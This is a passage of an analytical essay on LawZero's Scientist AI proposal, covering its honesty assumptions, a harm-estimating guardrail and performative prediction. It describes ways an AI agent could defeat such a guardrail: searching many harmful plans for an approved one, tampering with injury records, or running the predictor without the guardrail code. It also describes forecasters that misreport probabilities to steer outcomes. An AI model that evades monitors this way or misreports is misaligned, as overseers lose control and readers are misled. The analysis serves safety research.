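The main reason is that a shared fact compresses the reports. Suppose ten hospitals all report lung damage from the compound. If the reports were independent, and each hospital had the average 17.5% chance of making one, the probability of all ten would be 0.175¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. A model in which one fact about the compound affects all ten reports gives them a probability of about 26 in a million, which is nearly a thousand times higher, or about ten bits. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length,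 the model with the fact ends up with more weight if it is less than about ten bits longer.

But a shared opinion can compress the reports just as well, since all ten doctors may have read the same mistaken article. Bengio and colleagues reply that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, and that facts constrain one another in a way that opinions do not. Records of what two doctors said can both be accurate even if the doctors contradict each other, but the compound cannot be both harmful and harmless in the same conditions. A false hypothesis about the compound has to fit the chemistry, the hospital admissions and the laboratory tests all at once. This reply is convincing when the dataset contains many measurements, but much weaker when it contains little except opinion.

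A search of the web and recent papers found no experiment, by LawZero or anyone else, that trains a model on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues list tests of contextualization and epistemic caution as future work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale.

The closest evidence on compression comes from models trained on contradictory answers without any labels. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct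 solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. With the false rule it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the competing solutions were equally long, so it showed no preference for the truth. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a false rule. In one exception, the correct answer scored 55.6% against a false rule of a different kind. Krestnikov designed two further experiments to show that compression caused the preference for truth, but neither did.

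Krestnikov's models had no source labels, latent variables or outside measurements, so these results do not test Assumption 4.10 directly. But they weaken the simple argument that a predictor will favor truth because truth compresses well, since a consistent falsehood can compress equally well. If a whole industry relied on the same outdated exposure limit, its leaflets would agree with one another, and Scientist AI would need records from outside the industry to detect the mistake.

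Source labels might help it use those records. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models were trained on statements with two tags, one for reliable sources and one for unreliable ones. Later in training, the models absorbed new statements more fully when they carried the reliable tag. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to treat sources differently. The experiment did not test whether a model can work out the truth when all its sources share an error.

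### Keeping the meaning of a question

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning that it won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a question unless the data justify doing so (Assumption 4.11). Any ambiguity should make the answer less certain. The assumption matters if the operators ask, for example, whether "the manufacturer knew that the compound was dangerous". No instrument measures what a company knew, so the dataset contains only claims on the subject. The predictor would have learned the factual form partly from laboratory readings and proofs, and would have to apply it here.

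Suppose the operators ask whether the release is "safe", and the predictor gives 80% of the weight to the reading "nobody will be injured" and 20% to "the release is legal". If the release is certainly legal and has a 0.125 chance of injuring nobody, the answer is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.3. This is higher than the correct answer of 0.125, but still low enough to worry the operators. If the predictor had used only the legal reading, it would have answered 1.

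Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect factual sentences to keep their intended meaning. The same words appear in the claim "the compound is safe" and in the latent fact it is about, so the simplest network uses one representation for both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a private meaning would need extra description to do so. Language models can already interpret new combinations of familiar words, though Bengio and colleagues accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual sentence refers to the right thing.

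At the 2025 talk, Bengio named this as the part of the programme that might prove hardest. He had arguments that the meaning of latent variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out. The most worrying drift would be from "true" to "what experts would say". Experts' statements are also usually consistent, even when worded differently, so consistency checks could miss the change. To detect it, developers would need questions that they know the experts get wrong.

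### Who decides what counts as a fact?

All of this depends on contextualization, the step that rewrites the training data. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but say that they do not provide a completed algorithm. Their examples also leave the boundary between facts and claims unclear. They offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is not a single measurement, a computation or a mathematical proof. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while Bengio, in his talk, classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. A person could probably reconcile these examples by asking how well the evidence supports each statement, but an algorithm would have to make that judgement for an enormous number of sentences.

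Marking a claim as a fact is a much worse mistake than the reverse. If the algorithm records the laboratory's result as a claim, the predictor has to allow for the possibility that the laboratory misreported it, so the result counts for somewhat less. If the algorithm marks the leaflet's statement as a fact, the posterior probability of injury becomes zero, and no number of hospital records can raise it, because updating by Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero.

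This is a good reason for the rule that doubtful text becomes a claim. Bengio and colleagues also recommend checking for suspicious records and abstaining more often where data quality is in doubt. But a stricter rule leaves fewer facts in the dataset, which makes the predictor more dependent on Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11.

An early version may be less strict. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested using existing language models to label who said what and to pick out facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was the plan, but that the mathematics would probably not apply to such a "scrappy" system. Selecting facts by agreement would let a mistake that nearly everyone makes enter the dataset as a fact. The predictor would then learn to repeat that mistake in the factual form, which contextualization is supposed to prevent.

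In the full design, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to train only on contextualized data, so developers cannot start from an existing language model that has already learned to imitate people. They do suggest fine-tuning such a model as an experiment, to see whether the new data and objective make it safer or more accurate.

### Learning causes from records

A predictor trained only on existing records may also fail to learn what causes what. Suppose the plant has vented the compound only on cold days, and the hospital admits more people with breathing trouble on those days. Either the compound or the cold might be responsible. Both explanations fit every record equally well, so more records of the same kind would never change the odds between them. Releases on warm days could separate the two explanations, but the predictor cannot arrange them. If its prior favours one explanation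 because it is shorter, its greater confidence in that explanation comes from the prior, not from the hospital's records.

Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative, meaning that a growing dataset must eventually contain all the information about the causal model that observable facts can provide. Whoever collects the data has to satisfy this condition, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee a unique causal model. They mention that their framework cannot distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which the pounds determine the kilograms.

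The predictor can still learn about causes from the many experiments people have already done, because the dataset would include their results. If researchers once exposed randomly chosen animals to the compound, the predictor can learn from that trial without running its own. Time order also helps, because the framework excludes causal models in which an effect comes before its cause. If the records leave a cause uncertain, the posterior should be uncertain too. People, or the code around the predictor, could then run an experiment and add the result to the dataset for a later training run.

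These replies work well for questions that scientists have already studied. For a new compound, the right answer may be close to the prior until somebody tests it. Learning from records therefore limits how useful the predictor can be, but need not make it dishonest. The predictor would be dishonest in LawZero's sense if it reported more confidence about the cause than the posterior supported.

### Does the prior escape the impossibility result?

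The cold days create the same difficulty as Theorem 5.2, because the training data fit two explanations equally well. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

Scientist AI does not quite fit that description. Nobody grades its answers to questions about latent facts, and when two explanations fit the records equally well, its training target favours the shorter one. If an explanation in terms of facts is ten bits shorter than one in terms of opinions, a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit favours it by 1,024 to 1. Bengio and colleagues also don't claim that any finite amount of training is certain to succeed, so their proposal can be sound even though the theorem is correct.

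But the 1,024 to 1 figure depends on the assumption that factual explanations are shorter. Christiano and colleagues' objection to complexity penalties applies here too, because a human simulator can be simpler than an honest reporter if the predictor represents the world in unfamiliar terms. LawZero's design reduces this risk by stating its latent variables in ordinary language from the start, but the network that assigns their probabilities can still use other representations internally.

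The network may also fail to learn the posterior. The dataset contains no answers to questions about latent facts, so training can only check the predictor's answers indirectly, by whether they help to predict the records and are consistent with each other. The toxicologist in the earlier example doesn't know that some compounds turn into an irritant gas in damp air. A predictor could give "this compound is harmless" the probability that toxicologists would say so. It would predict her labels perfectly, and its answers would conflict very little. Records of injuries on humid days would expose the error and increase the loss. Without such records, only the prior favours the honest predictor, and training would have to make the network follow that prior on questions where it never receives an answer.

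Theorem 5.2 therefore does not strictly apply to Scientist AI with this prior, and the argument depends instead on Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11. This is still progress, because developers could test both assumptions by training predictors on contextualized data and asking them about facts withheld from training.

### Withholding without lying

In the 2025 talk, Bengio described a predictor that learns from statements whose truth is certain and then sorts statements into "true", "false" and "unknown". He claimed that a system trained in this way may withhold what it knows but will not lie. It might learn to recognise everything it can deduce, or only what people could have deduced with their own methods. In the second case, it would answer "unknown" to questions it could have settled. In both cases, with enough data and computation, its confident answers would be correct.

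The Explainer is supposed to limit how much the predictor withholds. The statements the Explainer proposes feed into the final probability, and training adjusts the predictor according to how well they explain the data. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises. This check doesn't cover knowledge that the network cannot put into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that safety does not require fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a predictor with a hidden aim would have to distort many estimates of harm in a coordinated way.

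Bengio considers the one-sided guarantee sufficient for safety, since people can refuse any action unless the predictor is confident that it is harmless. At the plant, "unknown" would mean keeping the compound in its tank, which works if the tank is sound. If the tank might burst, the operators have to compare two dangers, and "unknown" does not help them choose. Bengio and colleagues recognise that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

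The promise not to lie also depends on words keeping their meaning. If "safe" came to mean "what toxicologists call safe", the predictor could report 0.99 for a compound that every toxicologist had misjudged, and the operators would have no reason to doubt it.

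## Using the predictor to estimate harm to people

So far the plant's operators have asked the predictor about harm and decided what to do with the answer. LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail, which withholds an answer or blocks an action when the predictor estimates that the answer or action would raise the risk of harm too much. Bengio told Wiblin that this could be the design's first use. AI companies already run monitors around agents they do not fully trust, and a monitor can estimate how much harm an action could cause without having goals of its own.

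### From an estimate to a decision

People first specify a harmful event, H, as a statement that will turn out to be true or false. At the plant, H might be "The plant's emissions injure someone in the town this week." Before releasing an answer, the code around the predictor queries it for the probability of H if the operators receive that answer and the probability of H if they receive none.

Bengio and colleagues compare the two probabilities by their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, written logit p, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail computes

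Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))).

Here q is the answer and c is the context, which usually includes the question and can include earlier answers. The word "do" marks something the system does rather than something an observer learns. A withheld answer is usually evidence that the question was dangerous, but the guardrail needs only an estimate of what withholding the answer would cause. If Δ reaches α, a threshold people choose, the system returns "no prediction" instead of q.

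Suppose the risk of H is 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds the answer and 1 in 1,000 if the system releases it. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 2.3, from about −9.2 to about −6.9, so a threshold of 1 blocks the release. A threshold of 1 corresponds to multiplying the odds of harm by at most about 2.7.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 1 |
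|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.7 | Release |
| 20% | 40% | 0.98 | Release |

Because log-odds measure ratios, the guardrail allows much smaller increases in risk for rare harms than for likely ones. It can block an answer that adds less than one in a million to the risk of a rare harm, but pass one that adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a likely harm. This suits catastrophes, which start out very unlikely. If the plant's tank is already in poor condition, the operators should also limit the absolute risk.

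The guardrail measures what an answer would cause, so it can withhold an accurate answer. Suppose the operators will vent the compound if the report is below 0.1 and will otherwise keep it in a sound tank. A report of 0.875 passes because they would have kept the compound in the tank anyway. An honest report of 0.06 leads them to vent it. If the risk was 1 in 1,000 with the compound in its tank, venting raises the log-odds of harm by about 4.2, and the system withholds the report. The operators would therefore receive warnings much more often than reassurance.

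### Many small risks

An answer that adds 0.01 to the log-odds, a hundredth of the threshold, raises a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000. But if the system releases 1,000 such answers and the additions sum, the log-odds rise by 10 and the risk reaches about 69%. Every answer passes because each check starts from the risk already raised by earlier answers. After 500 answers, for example, the risk is about 1.5%, and the next check measures only how much one more answer would change that figure.

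The risks added by separate answers need not sum to their combined risk. Telling the same operator the same thing twice adds little. Harm can also be gradual. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, severe harm to users who start out healthy would probably take many replies, each of which leaves a user slightly more vulnerable. Answers can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might reveal that the compound turns into an irritant gas in damp air, and another might give the hour when fog will reach the town. The predictor has no memory, so the check can detect this combination only if the surrounding code puts the earlier answer into the context.

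For this reason Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on the whole deployment. The log-odds of H when the system answers every question through the guardrail must not exceed the log-odds when it never answers by more than A_safe. They take both probabilities from the exact posterior, because a faulty predictor might misestimate its own effects. They note that even a guardrail using the exact posterior could exceed the limit, since the effects of many acceptable answers could add up. Developers therefore have to check or assume this condition for each deployment.

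One way to meet the limit is to divide it among the answers. If A_safe is 1 and the system will give at most 1,000 answers, each may add 0.001. As long as the combined effect is no greater than the sum of these additions, a risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 stays below about 2.7 in 10,000. But the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.001 in 10,000, and a 1% error in either estimate would be ten times the allowed increase. Bengio and colleagues also mention a running budget, reduced after each answer by the risk that answer adds, but leave the details to future work. Harmless answers would no longer use up an equal share, but the estimates would need to be just as precise.

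### Why rare harms get little training

The guardrail relies on estimates of very small probabilities, and ordinary training does little to correct them. Suppose the right probability is 1 in 10,000 and the predictor reports one in a million. Under the logarithmic loss, the mistake adds an expected

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036

nats, the unit of this loss when it uses natural logarithms. Reporting 0.5 when the right probability is 0.7 costs about 0.082 nats, more than 200 times as much. The true probability still scores best, but a network with limited capacity gains more by improving almost anything else.

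The same mistake is large on the guardrail's scale. If the risk is one in a million when the system withholds the answer, releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6, but the predictor estimates no rise, so the answer passes the guardrail. The predictor can make this error without having a hidden aim, which would require it to underestimate harm in a coordinated way.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require safety questions, the ones used by the guardrail, to make up at least a fixed share of the training objective. If they made up only one in a million training questions, underestimating every one of them as above would add about 0.0000000004 nats to the average loss. With a share of 10%, it would add 0.000036 nats. That is 100,000 times more, but only about as much as reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 on one training question in 2,300 would add. The share only has to be greater than zero,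 so how much the requirement helps depends heavily on the share developers choose.

Deciding which questions belong in this share is also hard. The requirement covers every question whose answer could change the probability of H, and developers can't list those without already knowing which answers are dangerous. They could include far more questions than necessary, but this would use training time on harmless ones.

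The Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to assess, might help by splitting a rare harm into more common steps. Suppose a valve fails in 2% of releases, the air is damp enough in 10% of those cases, and people are close enough in 5% of the remaining cases. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. The predictor can estimate the probability of each step from far fewer records than it would need for the whole accident. But the errors multiply too, so if each estimate is half the true value, the final estimate is an eighth of the true risk. The method also doesn't help with accidents whose steps neither people nor the Explainer have identified.

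### Acting on the worst plausible theory

Even a perfectly trained predictor averages over different theories, and an average can hide a serious danger. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay by Bengio that preceded the current design, proposed a stricter rule. It rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts that the action would cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, an action that passes is safe.

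Suppose three theories about the compound fit the plant's records. The first has a posterior probability of 0.6 and predicts a 1% chance of injury. The second has a probability of 0.3 and predicts 2%. The third, which includes the reaction with damp air, has a probability of 0.1 and predicts 90%. The weighted average is about 10%, so operators who accept risks of up to 15% would vent the compound. Under the stricter rule, they would use the 90% estimate and not vent it.

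In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into mathematical bounds. They assume that the possible theories form a list, which may be infinite, and that the true theory is on it with a prior probability above zero.

Their simplest bound also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories make identical predictions. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. In the example this is the damp-air theory, with a product of 0.09. After enough observations, the chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

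The proof first shows that, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. Any other theory with a larger product must then predict more harm, because its probability is lower. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, so the operators could not tell whether they had enough.

Real observations are rarely independent, since what a plant does today affects what its records show tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues give a bound for such data that holds at every point in time, with a chosen level of confidence. Their method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With a fraction of 0.2, the damp-air theory is excluded, because its probability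 of 0.1 is only a tenth of the total, and the bound is 2%. With a fraction of 0.05, the theory is kept and the bound is 90%.

This works because data generated by the true theory seldom lower its probability by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below 5% of its prior value is at most 5%. So for 95% confidence, the fraction must be smaller than 0.05 times the true theory's prior probability.

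Nobody knows that prior probability. If the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight of roughly 1 in 10³⁰. A fraction small enough to guarantee keeping the true theory would also keep a vast number of wrong ones, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action.

### The exploding bandit

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and random noise raises or lowers each reward. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers options it expects to pay well, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each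 guardrail.

A guardrail that used the average over theories prevented all explosions when the permitted risk per choice was low, but allowed many when it was higher. The guardrail based on the time-proof bound rarely rejected anything when its fraction was near 1, and explosions were common. With a fraction near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At fractions in between, it did about as well as the first guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse. The rule for independent data was also very restrictive, but the game violates that rule's assumptions.

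Small risks added up here too. When the permitted risk was 10% per choice, explosions were common even with a guardrail that used the true theory. A 10% risk on each of 25 choices gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The game is far easier than the plant's problem because it has only 1,024 possible hidden lists, the true one is always among them, and the computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Even so, 95% confidence would require a fraction below about 0.00005, close to the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but gives little reason to expect a cautious guardrail to be useful. The 2026 design uses the average over theories and relies on a conservative threshold to allow for errors.

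### When the right theory is missing

All of these bounds fail if the approximate posterior leaves out the true theory. Bengio considered this the most serious kind of error. Including a false theory makes the system too cautious, and developers can correct slightly wrong probabilities with more training. But a network that gives a theory almost no weight will almost never generate it, so sampling from the network won't reveal that it is missing. At the plant, if none of the predictor's theories accounted for damp air, all of them would imply that the release was safe.

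Bengio suggested searching for theories that the network considers unlikely, and having the network assess every theory in the scientific literature. The system would then miss only theories that people had also missed. This would be better than relying on operators who know only part of the literature, but it would offer less protection against new hazards.

The records of harm can also mislead. One theory may define H as "someone was injured" and another as "the hospital recorded an injury". As long as the hospital keeps accurate records, the two fit the data equally well. If an AI agent running the plant found a way to stop the hospital from recording injuries, the second theory, under which no harm was occurring, would begin to fit the data better. Bengio and colleagues note that a cautious enough guardrail would probably still include both theories at the time of the first attempt. If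 tampering with the records counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail could block that attempt.

Another danger on their list of open problems is that agents may learn to find loopholes in the harm estimate. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 unrelated harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Epistemic caution limits how often the predictor is overconfident on users' ordinary questions, but it gives little protection against an agent that searches for the remaining errors.

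### Choosing the harmful event

The predictor can estimate the probability of H, but people have to decide what H should be. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision, one about values, and do not try to settle it. Their examples of H include a system reducing people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, and a system concentrating economic or political resources in a single actor beyond a set limit. Bengio proposed describing harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He advised against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could fit the labels too closely and miss what the examples had in common.

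The wording of H affects what the guardrail can detect. H is either true or false, so "someone is injured" counts one injury the same as a hundred. A very broad event, such as "someone in the country suffers a lung injury this week", may be almost certain whatever the plant does, and venting the compound would barely change its log-odds. A narrow event, such as "a worker at the plant is injured", would leave out people in the town. The operators would probably need several events, each with its own threshold, although the formal argument covers one event at a time.

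The predictor can weigh several readings of a statement, which gives people some protection when a definition is unclear, for example when it doesn't settle whether an asthma attack is an injury. This doesn't protect them if a clear definition leaves out something they care about.

Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a system that optimises against it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They reply that H doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to satisfy it. This reply is convincing when the predictor answers people's questions, but less so when the guardrail supervises an agent, because the agent may search for harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover.

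### The costs of withholding

Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what the data support, so their guarantee does not cover hazards that cannot be inferred from the data. Withholding an answer is cautious only if doing nothing is safe, so the choice of H is critical when the tank might burst. Including injuries from any cause in H lets the guardrail compare the dangers of venting and waiting, whereas counting only injuries from venting makes withholding an answer look safe even if it leads to an explosion.

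Blocking can also keep an agent from finishing harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on an AI coding agent in 300 runs. In 55 of them, the agent failed to finish some harmless work because a guardrail had intervened. These guardrails did not use a Bayesian predictor, so the figure can't be applied to Scientist AI. The result still suggests that developers should design what happens after a block as carefully as the block itself, since agents may give up on work they could have completed safely.

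Better engineering cannot remove every such drawback. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a computable guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. If no algorithm can, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't establish how often a guardrail will make mistakes in practice. It rules out a guardrail that is perfect for every policy, but it does not refute LawZero's claim, which is only that its guardrail limits an estimated risk.

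### Honest answers in the wrong hands

An accurate estimate of harm is as useful to someone who wants to cause harm as to someone who wants to prevent it. If an attacker asks which of 40 compounds would injure the most people, an honest answer would help the attacker injure more people. LawZero's safety argument does not cover such misuse. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, and that he wants international agreements alongside the technical work.

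The guardrail can stop some misuse. If the context makes the attacker's purpose clear, releasing the ranking raises the probability of H, so the system withholds the ranking. But the attacker could ask about each compound separately, from different accounts, so that no single context shows the pattern.

Refusals can also reveal information. If the system answers questions about 37 compounds and refuses to discuss three, the attacker learns which three to investigate. The formula handles this badly because the harm a refusal causes raises the estimated risk of withholding, which makes Δ smaller and the dangerous answer more likely to pass.

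The guardrail is separate code, which makes it easy to inspect but also easy to remove. Someone who got a copy of the predictor without that code could ask for the ranking directly, and a predictor trained to be honest would output it.

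## How forecasts influence the people who read them

The guardrail estimates an answer's effects because people act on what they read, and their actions can change the outcome being forecast. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden aim and its users have good intentions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

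### When can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would change how people behaved, and so change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

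*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple argument that a correct forecast can exist even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Let R(q) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast q, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(q) = q, in which case it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point. The graph of R lies inside a square whose diagonal marks the points where forecast and outcome are equal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

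The argument depends on the curve having no jumps. That is plausible for a large electorate, where a slightly different forecast changes only a few votes, but not for a handful of people who follow a rule. The chemical plant's operators, for example, vent the compound only if the predicted chance of injury is below 0.1. The true chance is 0.875 if they vent it and 0.001 if they don't. Any forecast below 0.1 is therefore far too low and any other forecast is far too high, so no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that the problem also arises in standard economic models. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

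A predictor can stay calibrated despite the jumps by choosing its answers partly at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find a randomised predictor that is calibrated on the outcomes it influences, however abruptly people react. At the plant, such a predictor might answer exactly 0.1 on about 89% of nights and very slightly less on the rest. Injuries would occur on about 10% of nights, so the answers would pass any calibration check that treats the two numbers as practically the same. Yet the true chance of injury would be 0.1% when the answer was exactly 0.1 and 87.5% when it was slightly lower.

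Perdomo also shows that a forecast can match the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation in them. In an extreme case, a bank's chance of failing always equals the probability the newspaper prints. A predictor that prints 0.5 for every bank is then perfectly calibrated, and half the banks fail.

### The bank run

In a bank run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate, q, of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. Some customers would withdraw their money whatever the newspaper printed, and others react to the number. The true chance of a run becomes

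p = 0.2 + 0.7q.

The self-consistent forecast solves q = 0.2 + 0.7q, which gives q = 2/3, or about 0.67. If the newspaper prints 0.67, the chance of a run is 0.67. But this honest forecast doesn't get the best Brier score.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.375 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A forecast of 1 is wrong, because the true chance of a run after publication is only 0.9, but its expected loss is less than half that of the honest forecast. A forecast of 0 also has a slightly lower expected loss than the honest one. A predictor that chose its forecast to minimise this loss, and could predict how customers react, would forecast 1, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. This would raise the chance of a run by 23 percentage points, even though the bank's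 failure was not its goal.

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, brought this kind of feedback into the theory of machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a website that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves wrong, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

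The theory distinguishes two goals that coincide in ordinary machine learning. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from its use, no other model has a lower loss. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that results from its own use. In the bank example, 0.67 is stable and 1 is optimal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in a model's loss into learning, or fitting the world as it is, and steering, or changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 0.67 and switches to 1. If customers didn't react, the expected loss would rise from 0.22 to 0.33, because 1 is a less accurate forecast when the chance is 0.67. Their reaction then lowers the loss by 0.23, to 0.10, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

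### Why proper scoring rules fail

The incentive to misreport in the bank example is general. If q is the reported probability and p is the true one, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term, the penalty for misreporting, barely increases when the report is only slightly dishonest. But when p depends on q, the same small misreport can reduce the first term, the uncertainty about the outcome, roughly in proportion to its size. In the bank example, adding 0.01 to the honest forecast of 0.67 raises the chance of a run by 0.007 and lowers the expected loss by about 0.0024. An honest forecast between 0 and 1 can have the lowest loss only if small changes in the report don't influence the outcome, or if the true chance is exactly one half, where uncertainty is greatest.

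Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that other proper rules have the same weakness. Their result covers every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true probability gets the best expected score. For any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, people could react in a way that makes it the only self-consistent forecast but still gives a different report a better expected score. This holds even if a change in the report always causes a smaller change in the true probability.

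A second theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues shows that such cases are typical. If people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and optimal. This holds for the logarithmic loss too. In the bank example, a forecast of 1 is too risky under that loss, because the loss is infinite if no run occurs, but the best-scoring report is still about 0.96, when the true chance is about 0.87.

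The direction of the misreport depends on how strongly people react. If the bank's customers reacted less to the newspaper's forecast, so that the true chance of a run was 0.2 + 0.3q, the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.29. But a report of 0.125 would have the lowest expected Brier loss, and the true chance would then be about 0.24. A predictor that minimized its loss would therefore make a run slightly less likely than an honest one would, but it would tell readers worried about their savings that the risk was about half its real size.

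Oesterheld and colleagues also prove limits on how wrong an optimal report can be. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the gap between the report and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence times the distance between the report and one half. With the less attentive customers, the limit is 0.3 × 0.375, or about 0.11, which equals the actual gap. With the original customers and a report of 1, the limit is 0.35 but the actual gap is only 0.1, because the report can't go any higher. The limit is reassuring where a forecast has little influence. If moving the report from 0 to 1 changes the true chance by only 0.02, an optimal report can't be off by more than 0.01.

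To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random ways in which a forecast over five outcomes could influence their probabilities. They found the optimal report in 948 cases and stopped the rest after two minutes. The distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, about what results from overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. It was above about 0.14 in a quarter of the cases. The simulations are simplified, with linear and often strong influence, so these figures don't estimate how far a real predictor's reports would be from the true probabilities.

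A better scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the optimal report arbitrarily close to honest, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. A predictor might be penalized heavily for a small error near two thirds and barely at all for the same error near one half, so it would learn to be more careful about some probabilities than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached the same basic conclusion from a separate model of yes-or-no forecasts, in which proper rules failed to deter experts from manipulating the world.

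### Would training reward the influence?

All these results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence and chooses the report with the best expected score. They do not show whether training would produce such a forecaster.

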